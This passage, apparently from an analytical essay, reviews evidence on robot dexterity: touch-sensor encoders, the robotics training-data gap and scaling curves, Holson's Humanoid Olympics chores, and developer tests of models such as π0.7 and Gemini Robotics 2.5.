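The claim that nobody can record touch properly is now the most outdated. When Brooks wrote, each type of sensor produced its own kind of reading, so a network trained on one type couldn't interpret readings from another. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a common format. The project, from the robotics company Robbyant, collected about 5,000 hours of touch recordings, two thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. It used three types of sensor, which detect pressure through changes in electrical resistance, shifts in a magnetic field, or images from a tiny camera that films a soft fingertip deforming.

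The team mapped every sensing point to a position on a standard fingertip. They then hid 80% of the points and trained a network to use the remaining ones to predict an abstract description of the hidden contact. This produced an encoder, a network that turns raw touch readings into a form other networks can use. They attached it to four existing robot-control models and tested each on 26 real tasks, such as closing a zipper and moving an egg, with 20 trials per task.

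| Control model | Success without touch | With raw touch readings | With encoded touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 55% | 70% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48% | 57% | 73% |
| T-Rex | 45% | 57% | 69% |

Raw touch readings helped much less than encoded ones, and in 22 of the 104 pairings of task and model they made the robot perform worse. LingBot-VLA's success rate at moving eggs fell from 65% to 29% with raw readings, but was 66% with encoded ones. These results are good evidence for Brooks's view that learning needs a well-engineered way of encoding the signal. They also support his claim that touch matters, although Han and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where it would. But they weaken the claim that touch has no such encoding, because a first version now exists. The encoder even worked on a hand whose model of sensor was not in its training data.

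The best model is still far from human performance. It failed about a quarter of the time, even though it was trained on at least 200 demonstrations of each task. The recordings also cover mainly the fingertips, with little from the palm.

Playing touch back to a person is harder than recording it. Brooks praised a device from Agrawal's group, a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimeters from the wearer's own. He first wrote that it reproduced the robot's touch sensations on the wearer's skin, but later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only forces at the joints. Playback let telephone engineers check that they had kept the right parts of a voice. Without playback for touch, researchers can only train a robot on the recording and see whether the robot improves.

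### Where touch helps, and how much is enough

Touch helps most when the robot has to fit things together or cannot see its fingers. With the LuxTac sensor, a robot put a peg in a hole in 13 of 15 trials, up from 6 with vision alone. The sensor made no real difference when the robot had to sort smooth cubes from dotted ones, which *LuxTac* (2026) attributes to the sensing points being more than four millimeters apart. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a kitchen test in which a robot turned a knob, moved a pan and added salt. The robot could not see its fingers when it reached for the salt, and it completed that step in 75% of attempts with touch and 15% without.

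The type of touch sensing matters too. A sensor that measures only pressure misses the sideways force that builds up when a key catches on the edge of a lock. In *OpenTac* (2026), robots that could sense sideways force inserted the key 62% of the time, compared with 43% for robots that sensed only pressure. When inserting a plug, robots that sensed only pressure did no better than robots with no touch sensing.

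Touch sensing helps less reliably with objects the robot has not trained on. *SoTa* (2026) tested soft touch-sensitive skins on three tasks, with one training object for each. Touch improved success on all three tasks with the training objects. With unfamiliar objects, it helped a lot with boxes, did not help with plugs, and made the robot worse at picking up cups. Adding recordings from human hands improved the results in every condition, especially with unfamiliar objects. This suggests that the robot had learned what one particular cup feels like, and that more varied touch data may solve the problem.

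A robot probably doesn't need anything like 17,000 receptors. In *Tactile Genesis*, Chung, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot hand that rotated objects in its palm, moved them into new positions and spun a screwdriver. About 200 sensing points were enough if they covered the whole hand, and covering the palm and the lower parts of the fingers helped more than improving the fingertips. In the simulations of *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026), a robot with no touch sensing isolated a single pellet 85% of the time. For two or three pellets, a patch of just 16 sensing points raised success by about 20 percentage points.

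These numbers make the hardware problem look much smaller than the comparison with human skin does, but they come from simulation. Chung and colleagues also tested a real hand, but it has sensors only in its fingertips, as most commercial hands do, so they could not test whole-hand coverage. The real hand completed the palm rotation only once or twice per attempt, about what the simulation predicted for fingertip sensors alone.

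Some touch skills can be learned without a large dataset. In *Touch2Trace* (2026), a robot hand learned to follow a cable with its fingers, without a camera, from ten minutes of teleoperated demonstrations. But this is one skill with one kind of object, and a general-purpose robot would need many more.

### Plans and reflexes

The evidence is mixed on Brooks's other claim, that a direct map from sensing to movement is the wrong thing to learn. The Berlin hand is an extreme case in his favor, since it follows a fixed plan with no sensing. *Touch Where It Matters* (2026) describes a less extreme design. One network moves the arm using cameras, and while the gripper is holding something, a separate network adjusts the grip by touch, 60 times a second instead of 30. Combining everything in one network may also hurt performance. In a study that *Physical AI* cites, adding touch to a network that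 controlled arm and hand together lowered success from 95% to 82%, although the same signals helped a network that controlled only the hand.

Han and colleagues, however, gained 14 to 25 percentage points by feeding encoded touch into ordinary policies and changing nothing else. In the recorded runs, the robots adjusted their grip and timing when a zipper engaged or a cap came loose, rather than simply replaying the demonstrated movement. So a direct map can learn some of the adjusting that Brooks has in mind. The encoder helps by covering about the last half second of touch, not just the present instant. But the tasks were short, so they provide little evidence about whether such a network could plan a long manual job.

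Frank Park, who co-wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics*, is harsher than Brooks. He told Quanta Magazine that the design of vision-language-action models is "just all wrong" and should be replaced with one that learns force and acceleration from the start. Tedrake wants larger models and more data. The results with added touch are closer to Tedrake's view, because existing models improved without a redesign.

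### Fingers that last

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated his forecast that "deployable dexterity" will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036. He specified "deployable", an important qualifier because a hand that works in a laboratory may not hold up on the job. In the 2025 essay, Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers that were strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. In October 2026, Tesla admitted that the hand was still the main hardware problem, which suggests that he was right about at least one well-funded company.

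Designers have made hands cheaper, faster and softer. *CRAFT* (2026) presents an open-source hand that costs less than $600. Its soft joints and rigid links let it yield in a collision but still be precise. The hand that can form 28 human grasps straightens its fingers at up to 1,432 degrees per second, about twice human speed. According to *Language Conditioned Multi-Finger Dexterous Manipulation Enabled by Physical Compliance* (2024), springy joints also reduce the need for complex touch control, which fits the Berlin results.

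Modern electric motors can double as force sensors because the current they draw is closely proportional to the force they exert. A reader of the essay suggested that once engineers build the right mechanism, the computing will follow quickly. Brooks replied that some of the sensing has to be in the skin, where the hand meets the object, rather than in the motors. However, the skin also wears more than any other part of the hand.

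Few public figures exist on how long such fingers and skins last. A robot that grips something every ten seconds closes its hand 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, or about 720,000 times in a working year. The tests by Han and colleagues, among the largest of touch on real robots, totaled 6,240 attempts across all models and both types of hand, which equals a little over two shifts of work at one grip per attempt.

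## Is there enough data to train a general-purpose robot?

Experiments with robot hands stay this small because every attempt needs a physical robot and usually a person to watch it. The same requirements limit training data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the Science Robotics editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings then known lasted about one year.

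### How text turns into years

Goldberg took the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. An adult reads about 250 words a minute and a token is about three quarters of a word, so an adult reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. Someone reading nonstop would read about 175 million tokens a year and need 100,000 years to read 17.5 trillion. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training sets of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about right.

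Language models were already impressive with far less data. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter, or about 1,700 years of reading by the same arithmetic. Anyone seeking a "ChatGPT moment" for robots could reasonably aim for something closer to that amount.

Robot data is scarce because people don't produce it as a byproduct of other activities. People wrote the internet's text for their own reasons, and AI companies collected it afterwards. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement. Factories have thousands of robots that could supply such pairs, but owners save little of the data, and most of the machines repeat a single weld or paint stroke. Many people and robots working in parallel collected the one-year dataset in less than a year. Goldberg points out that at this rate a ChatGPT-sized collection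 would take 100,000 years. That figure is more useful as a measure of size than as a forecast, since the rate was never going to stay constant.

### Four ways to get more

Teleoperation is the most direct method. While an operator steers the robot through a task, a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint, and the network later learns to predict what the operator did next. The recordings suit the robot perfectly because they come from it. But every hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time and the use of a robot, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. Goldberg's 100,000 years are 876 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 438,000 operators if every recording is usable. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to almost $9 billion, which few companies besides the largest technology companies could afford.

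Simulation needs no operators and runs much faster than real time. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, Figure simulated years of trial and error at walking in a few hours, and the resulting network worked on the physical robot. The start-up Skild trained a controller for four-legged robots for 1,000 simulated years, and the controller kept the robot going even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

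A walking robot touches the world mainly through its feet, and a controller that has practiced on thousands of random terrains can cope with a floor that differs slightly from them. Gripping an object leaves less room for error. Goldberg explains that a grip depends on exactly where edges meet, on tiny deformations of the material, and on friction that changes with microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure these well enough to simulate them, and an error of less than a millimeter can make the robot drop a glass of water.

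Trial and error in simulation also has trouble getting started. A robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, so it never gets a reward to learn from. When researchers tried to teach a simulated robot this task in 2017, rewarding only success didn't work. With rewards for partial progress, the robot learned the task after 50 hours of training, but its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

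The Allen Institute for AI has since tried to overcome the inaccuracy by varying the simulated environments. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 different environments, and the trained model could make a real robot put an apple on a plate. They left out fitting parts together, cloth, rope and food, which are part of many jobs that people want humanoids to do.

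YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of the gap. But the footage is two-dimensional, and training a robot requires data on how each finger moved in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to recover those movements accurately in the foreseeable future. Ordinary video doesn't record touch either.

Companies have responded by making their own video. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free. Its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Other companies have people wear gloves or exoskeletons that measure the hand's movement directly, which avoids the problem with YouTube. Wearable recorders have become the largest source of data, though they weren't among Goldberg's four.

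The remaining source of data is robots that already do paid work. Goldberg favors this source and has a financial interest in it, because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. The robots drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years they collected 22 robot-years of data from more than 100 million packages, or about one package every seven seconds. Ambi used the data to improve its sorting and to teach its robots to stack packages, a very different skill. Waymo does something similar with its robot taxis.

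But a robot has to be useful before a customer will put it to work, which Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls a "chicken-and-egg problem". Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and combining neural networks with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which people design and test each part of the software separately. The robots become reliable enough to sell, and their data then helps them learn related skills. This plan makes sense for a business, but it would fill the data gap slowly. Ambi gathered about 5.5 robot-years of data a year, so a thousand companies like it would need 18 years to fill the gap.

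### What companies have collected since

The totals have grown greatly since Goldberg's editorial. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, growing by 10,000 hours a week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Tesla had more than 500,000 hours for Optimus by September 2026 and hoped to double that by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video. Maniformer has also passed a million hours, after delivering more than 20,000 wearable recorders, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*.

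The largest collections, however, are mostly recordings of people. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports that the basic training of both its models used only recordings from devices that people wore, and no robot data, although the company's first post referred to "robot data operations". Goldberg was counting data from robots, with motor commands. The largest general dataset of that kind with published results is probably the 30,000 hours used to train AgiBot's model *GE-Act 2.0* (2026).

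| Collection | Hours | Years, around the clock | Who or what is moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset | 3,500 | 0.4 | Robots |
| Largest dataset known to Goldberg, 2025 | About 8,800 | 1 | Teleoperated robots |
| AgiBot, for GE-Act 2.0 | 30,000 | 3.4 | Robots |
| Ambi, 2025 | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting packages |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People |
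| Tesla, September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People and teleoperated robots |
| Dyna | Over 1 million | 114 | People |
| Maniformer | Over 1 million | 114 | People |

So the gap has shrunk about a hundredfold if recordings of people count in full, and only a few times if they don't.

### What Tesla's training fleet could add

Tesla wants to collect robot data on a much larger scale. Musk told analysts in October 2026 that the company needs 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots to practice tasks in an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). If each robot practiced 20 hours a day, with four hours for charging and repairs, 20,000 robots would produce 400,000 hours of data a day, or about 16,700 years of data each year. In 30 hours, they would collect as much as Tesla had in total by September, and in six years they would reach Goldberg's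 100,000 years.

The time required depends heavily on what the robot must be able to do. 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* that Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot who also runs Maniformer, thinks robots need about 100 million hours of data to reach their ChatGPT moment. Yao defines this as the point when a robot understands open-ended instructions out of the box and completes common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. He sells data, so he benefits from a large estimate, but his is still only about a ninth of Goldberg's.

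| Target | Hours | With 20,000 robots | With 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's reading time | 15 million | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Yao's estimate | 100 million | 8 months | 16 months |
| Goldberg's gap | 876 million | 6 years | 12 years |

Twenty hours a day is optimistic for a robot whose hands and gears Tesla is still trying to make durable. At ten hours, all the times in the table double. Tesla also has to build the fleet first. The Information's sources spoke of several hundred robots a week in August, with a goal of more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026. At 1,000 a week, building all 20,000 would take about five months.

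The bigger uncertainty is how much a robot learns from an hour of practice. A robot that can't yet do a task will mostly record failures, as in the hammer experiment. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said the robots would first learn by watching people and then practice on their own, which should help. Failures can also be useful. GE-Act 2.0 has one network that predicts the next state of the scene and another that works out which movement would lead there. The second network can learn from a failed grasp, because the recording still shows what the movement did.

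### Why hours alone mislead

Tesla now has half a million hours of data, nearly 60 times what Goldberg could find anywhere in 2025, yet Optimus still has trouble when a task differs slightly from its training. Infobae reports that teaching it a fairly simple new task can take several days.

Variety is part of the explanation. Ten thousand hours of lifting the same box teach a robot little about lifting a bag of oranges. AgiBot's team tested GE-Act 2.0 on 20 groups of skills and found that its success correlated strongly (0.80) with how well the training data covered the skill. Generalist found that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. The 20,000 robots in one Tesla building could easily produce a huge amount of similar data unless the company keeps changing the objects and the rooms.

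Better training methods can also matter more than extra data. Generalist roughly doubled its dataset between its two models, and average success on a few selected tasks rose from 64% to 99%. Doubling the data would not normally improve results that much, and the company also credits practice on the real robot and changes in training.

*GE-Act 2.0* offers encouraging evidence that data from one robot can help train another. One of its two test robots supplied less than 2% of the data but still gained 17.7 percentage points as the whole collection grew. The benefit of human video seems to depend on scale. In *UniWAM* (2026), human video began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours, and it helped more as the dataset grew. This is good news for companies with a million hours, but it doesn't show how many hours of human video equal one hour of robot data.

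The 100,000-year figure also compares hours of reading with hours of recorded activity, which are very different. A recipe takes two minutes to read and an hour to cook, so an hour of text covers far more events than an hour of recording, but the recording shows thousands of small movements that the recipe leaves out. The number of hours counted as a year also varies. Dyna describes its million hours as 170 years because it counts only the hours a person is awake. Goldberg's number could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and nobody can currently tell which.

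### Will data solve robotics?

Science Robotics published a debate on this question, *Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), alongside the editorial. The debate is based on a live event that Goldberg moderated in May 2025 at a robotics conference in Atlanta. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes who argued what.

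Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for a data-driven approach. Rus said that physics provides clean models of controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere and no such model captures folding laundry. Her group puts sensors on volunteers in a kitchen and records their gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop and pour. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot started to recover from its mistakes, which engineers used to program by hand.

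Aude Billard of EPFL, Frank Park of Seoul National University and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT defended mathematical models. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly, so more data without structure will produce brittle robots. Park wanted to build in existing knowledge of motion and force from physics and biology. Kaelbling worried about safety, because a system that nobody understands may work well and then suddenly fail. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech recommended combining models with learning from data, having seen robots that learned from raw data alone struggle with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

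The disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. Tedrake said that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that solving it may take decades. Goldberg accepts that end-to-end learning will eventually win and questions only how soon. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favor hand-designed planning now believes that data will solve robotics "eventually", and expects robots to collect much of it themselves once human demonstrations run short. People closer to the industry expect faster progress. At the Shanghai forum where Yao spoke in July 2026, which AgiBot and Maniformer hosted, several speakers expected the ChatGPT moment in two to five years.

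Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, rejects the premise that robots need 100,000 years of data. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. Tesla has already collected over 30 times as many hours of data. LeCun concludes that machines need a better way to learn, based on predicting how the world will change, and that more examples to copy won't be a substitute. The comparison is a little unfair, because a child starts with a brain and body that evolution has shaped for the job, and learns by touching things as well as watching. But it does show that learning doesn't always require that much data.

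AgiBot and Dyna have adopted part of this idea. Their latest systems are "world-action models", which predict how a scene will unfold and use the prediction to choose a movement. These models still need a lot of data.

### What the scaling curves show

A scaling curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. Such curves gave language-model companies the confidence to spend billions, because they could predict what the next, larger model would gain. In 2025 and 2026 several groups published curves for robots, and all of them point upward:

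- In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success rose steadily from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, with a similar trend on three types of robot.
- *EgoScale* (2026) used 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. The model's prediction error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours, and real robots improved along with it.
- *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found the same kind of line for success rates from 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, and released the whole dataset.
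- Generalist found a power law between the amount of training data and the error on later tasks such as handling clothes.

This supports the optimists, because two years earlier nobody could be sure that robot learning would scale at all. But the improvement is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much data. *GE-Act 2.0* tested a model on 100 real tasks in unfamiliar settings, without extra training for each task. Increasing the data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised success on one robot from 17.1% to 44.1%, or about 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. If that continued, 90% would take about 75 million hours, or 8,600 years. The estimate is crude, but it's close to Yao's 100 million.

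Dyna's curve covers the most data. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores on 14 tasks, after some additional training on robots, as 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. If that trend continues, the 10 million hours Dyna hopes for next would bring the score to about 64%. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot never succeeded with up to 100,000 hours of video but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Optimists can fairly hope for more such jumps, but if the key task was one of the 14 and they count equally, it accounts for more than six of the eight points gained between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other tasks barely improved.

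Precise work may be harder still. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a square hole, varying the clearance and the number of demonstrations. The failure rate followed a power law:

log(failure rate) = a · log(number of demonstrations) + b

The more negative *a* is, the more each demonstration helps. With 10 millimeters of clearance, *a* was −0.72, so cutting failures to a tenth takes about 25 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimeters it was −0.19, and the same improvement would take more than 100,000 times as many. Xu and colleagues also estimated that for this task, no amount of data would be enough below a clearance of 2.35 millimeters. Better equipment can lower that limit, as adding a camera to the robot's wrist did. The study used a standard network without large-scale pretraining, and Generalist's results suggest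 that pretraining greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a curve for putting apples on plates also applies to assembling electronics.

Robots may also come to need less data for each new skill. In August 2026, Generalist's next model learned short, simple tasks from a single demonstration, though IoT Tech News (2026) called its success rates modest. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robots, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and its video. If general models can already handle most of a task, robot data only has to supply the physical part, and robot datasets don't need to be as large as the internet.

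Without such a shortcut, the schedule depends on how fast the collections grow. The research group Epoch AI found that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to Potter. If the largest robotics collections, now at a million hours, grow at the same rate, they would reach 4 million hours by the end of 2027, when Musk expects Optimus to be very useful. They would pass Yao's 100 million hours in early 2030 and Goldberg's 100,000 years in late 2031. Tesla's fleet could collect data faster, but only if the robots last and their practice is varied enough to be worth recording.

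## What can the newest robots do when tested?

Robots have so far improved much faster at some tasks than at others. In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed spins, jumps and backflips in a martial-arts routine at China's Spring Festival Gala. The robots at the 2025 gala had walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. In August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall* (2025) reported that the winner a year earlier took 21.50 seconds. The 2026 winner crashed into a padded barrier after the race, and staff carried almost all the runners off on stretchers.

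### Why a backflip is easier than picking up a can

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Acrobatics are very hard for a person, but picking up a Coke can is very hard for a robot.

A robot has more to predict when it handles objects than when it does a backflip. In a backflip, almost everything that matters is the robot's own body, and engineers know its weight and the strength of its motors. As Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." But a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each move and change shape differently when a robot lifts them, and no simple model covers all three.

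How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is hard to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so people are very good at handling objects but don't notice how they do it, and therefore can't write the skill down as a program.

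The paradox is about what people can program, though, and a network can learn a skill that nobody can explain if it has enough examples. Chores are a good test of whether robots have started to learn such skills.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, was disappointed by the first Robot Games in August 2025. People steered many of the competing robots with joysticks or tablets, as The Robot Report noted, and Holson thought the public would rather have robots that do chores. The next month he filmed himself doing 15 everyday tasks and challenged robot makers to match him. The rules in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* required a general-purpose robot to work autonomously, in one uncut video at normal speed, and allowed it up to ten times as long as he had taken.

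Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and hanging up a dress shirt three to ten years. On December 22, about three and a half months after the challenge, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done 10 of the 15. By the time Holson wrote his next list in January 2026, only three were unclaimed:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
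| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
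| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence's robot peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts it anyway, for a total of 11. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve. The key task was also easier than Holson had intended. He wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand and the robot to line up the right one without using its other hand. Physical Intelligence let the robot pick the key up from a table and use both hands.

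Physical Intelligence took π0.6, a model already trained on many other tasks, and fine-tuned it on teleoperated demonstrations of each new task. Most tasks required less than nine hours of data, and the sock task required 176 successful examples. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. With partial credit for unfinished attempts, they completed an average of 72% of a task. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

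As a control, the company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, with no earlier robot training, for the same tasks. That model never completed one, and on average it got 9% of the way. So what π0.6 had learned from other tasks carried over to these, as it would need to in a general-purpose robot.

A 52% success rate is still far too low for a machine that people rely on. Physical Intelligence called this an initial solution and had not used all its methods for raising reliability. The contest didn't require it to, because one good video is enough to win a medal, and a robot that succeeds half the time can produce one in about two attempts.

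The equipment surprised Holson most. He had picked tasks that he thought would need force sensors or many-fingered hands, and Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and two-finger grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote in a comment that Robots and Startups reprinted. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the network can infer the force from that. Several tasks that seemed to need touch evidently don't, which is the best evidence so far against Brooks's view that dexterity depends on touch. It doesn't refute him, because the robots were slow and unreliable, and they learned from recordings of robots rather than from the videos of human hands that he mainly criticizes.

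In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era announced that its robot had peeled an orange without a tool. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. Xingdong Era's robot also turned a sock inside out after 120 examples, compared with 176 for Physical Intelligence's, and took about a quarter less time on the key task. Xingdong Era passed the leader within four months, which is fast, even if it was only on three tasks.

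### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson published 15 new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. They include catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk, hammering a nail, opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. Several readers had complained that the robots in the first round only waved the sponge around, so one new task is to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

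Going slowly helped robots with the first list, but some of these tasks don't allow it, such as the one with an egg in the air. Others are longer. In the trash task, the robot pulls the bag from the can, carries it through a door, down two or three steps and through a gate, and then takes the tote to the curb.

By about the start of September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15. This contrasts sharply with the first list, but a missing announcement is weaker evidence than a failed attempt because companies may have been working on other things.

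### What happens when the setting is new

Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The company tried to handle such changes better with its next model, π0.7. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in April without extra training for each task.

One set of tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Robots had to follow 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill, and the π0.7 model followed them much more often than the two previous models. To check whether the models were following instructions or repeating habits, the researchers also had them put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of everything they had practiced. Older models tended to sort the items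 the usual way, and π0.7 was much better at following the instruction.

In another test, Physical Intelligence changed the robot. It had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms, then ran the model on two large industrial arms that had never folded laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time over 30 trials. They were steering the same clumsy arms, and anyone folding a shirt by hand would do far better. But the model was doing more than replaying recordings, because it changed its technique to suit the new arms, gripping the cloth from straight above instead of at an angle.

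The best-known test involved a sweet potato and an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The researchers told the robot to load the sweet potato. It made a few false starts and did only part of the job.
2. A person talked it through the job in steps, such as "open the air fryer". It did much better.
3. The researchers trained a second network on those spoken steps, so that it could give the instructions itself. The robot then worked alone about as well as it had with the coach.

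Nobody teleoperated the robot to teach it this task, so adding a skill by coaching takes much less work than giving hundreds of demonstrations. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, the researcher Lucy Shi recalls that an early version succeeded 5% of the time, and 95% after she spent half an hour rephrasing the instructions.

It is harder to say how new the task was. After a long search of the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, and some related ones in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with a collection this large, they can't be certain which tasks are new to the robot. They add that recombining old skills is the goal, and a buyer would probably agree. But this means that their 60% to 80% success rate on unfamiliar tasks probably overstates how well a robot would do on work that resembles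 nothing in the data.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, has the widest range of tests. The company tried it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, using a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. The model also controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where they sorted loose parts into trays with 96% success after a few weeks of extra training.

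Put side by side, these results show success falling as more of the situation is new, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison:

| Test | What was new to the robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorting car parts | Little, after weeks of extra training | 96% |
| π0.7, tasks in its training data | Little | Often over 90% |
| π0.7, folding a shirt | The robot's arms | 80% |
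| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks or pairings of task and robot | The task or the robot | 60–80% |
| Figure, household tasks in 30 homes | The home | 56% |

The developers ran all of these tests themselves, on tasks they picked. A public benchmark allows a fairer comparison, but the available scores are for older models. On one called MolmoSpaces, π0.7's predecessor π0.5 scores 20.5%, and a version compressed by Multiverse Computing scores 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The smaller copy's ten-point lead suggests that π0.5 was poorly tuned for the test, so its low score is weak evidence of what π0.7 could do.

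How companies use these models is perhaps a better guide. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest ones to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine of collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, took four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts. That is quick enough for a small manufacturer, but the robot cannot yet do a new job just because someone asks.

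### Why long tasks are harder than they look

Most of these tests last a few minutes, but a job lasts hours, and small error rates compound over many steps. If a task has *n* steps and the robot succeeds at each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

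| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
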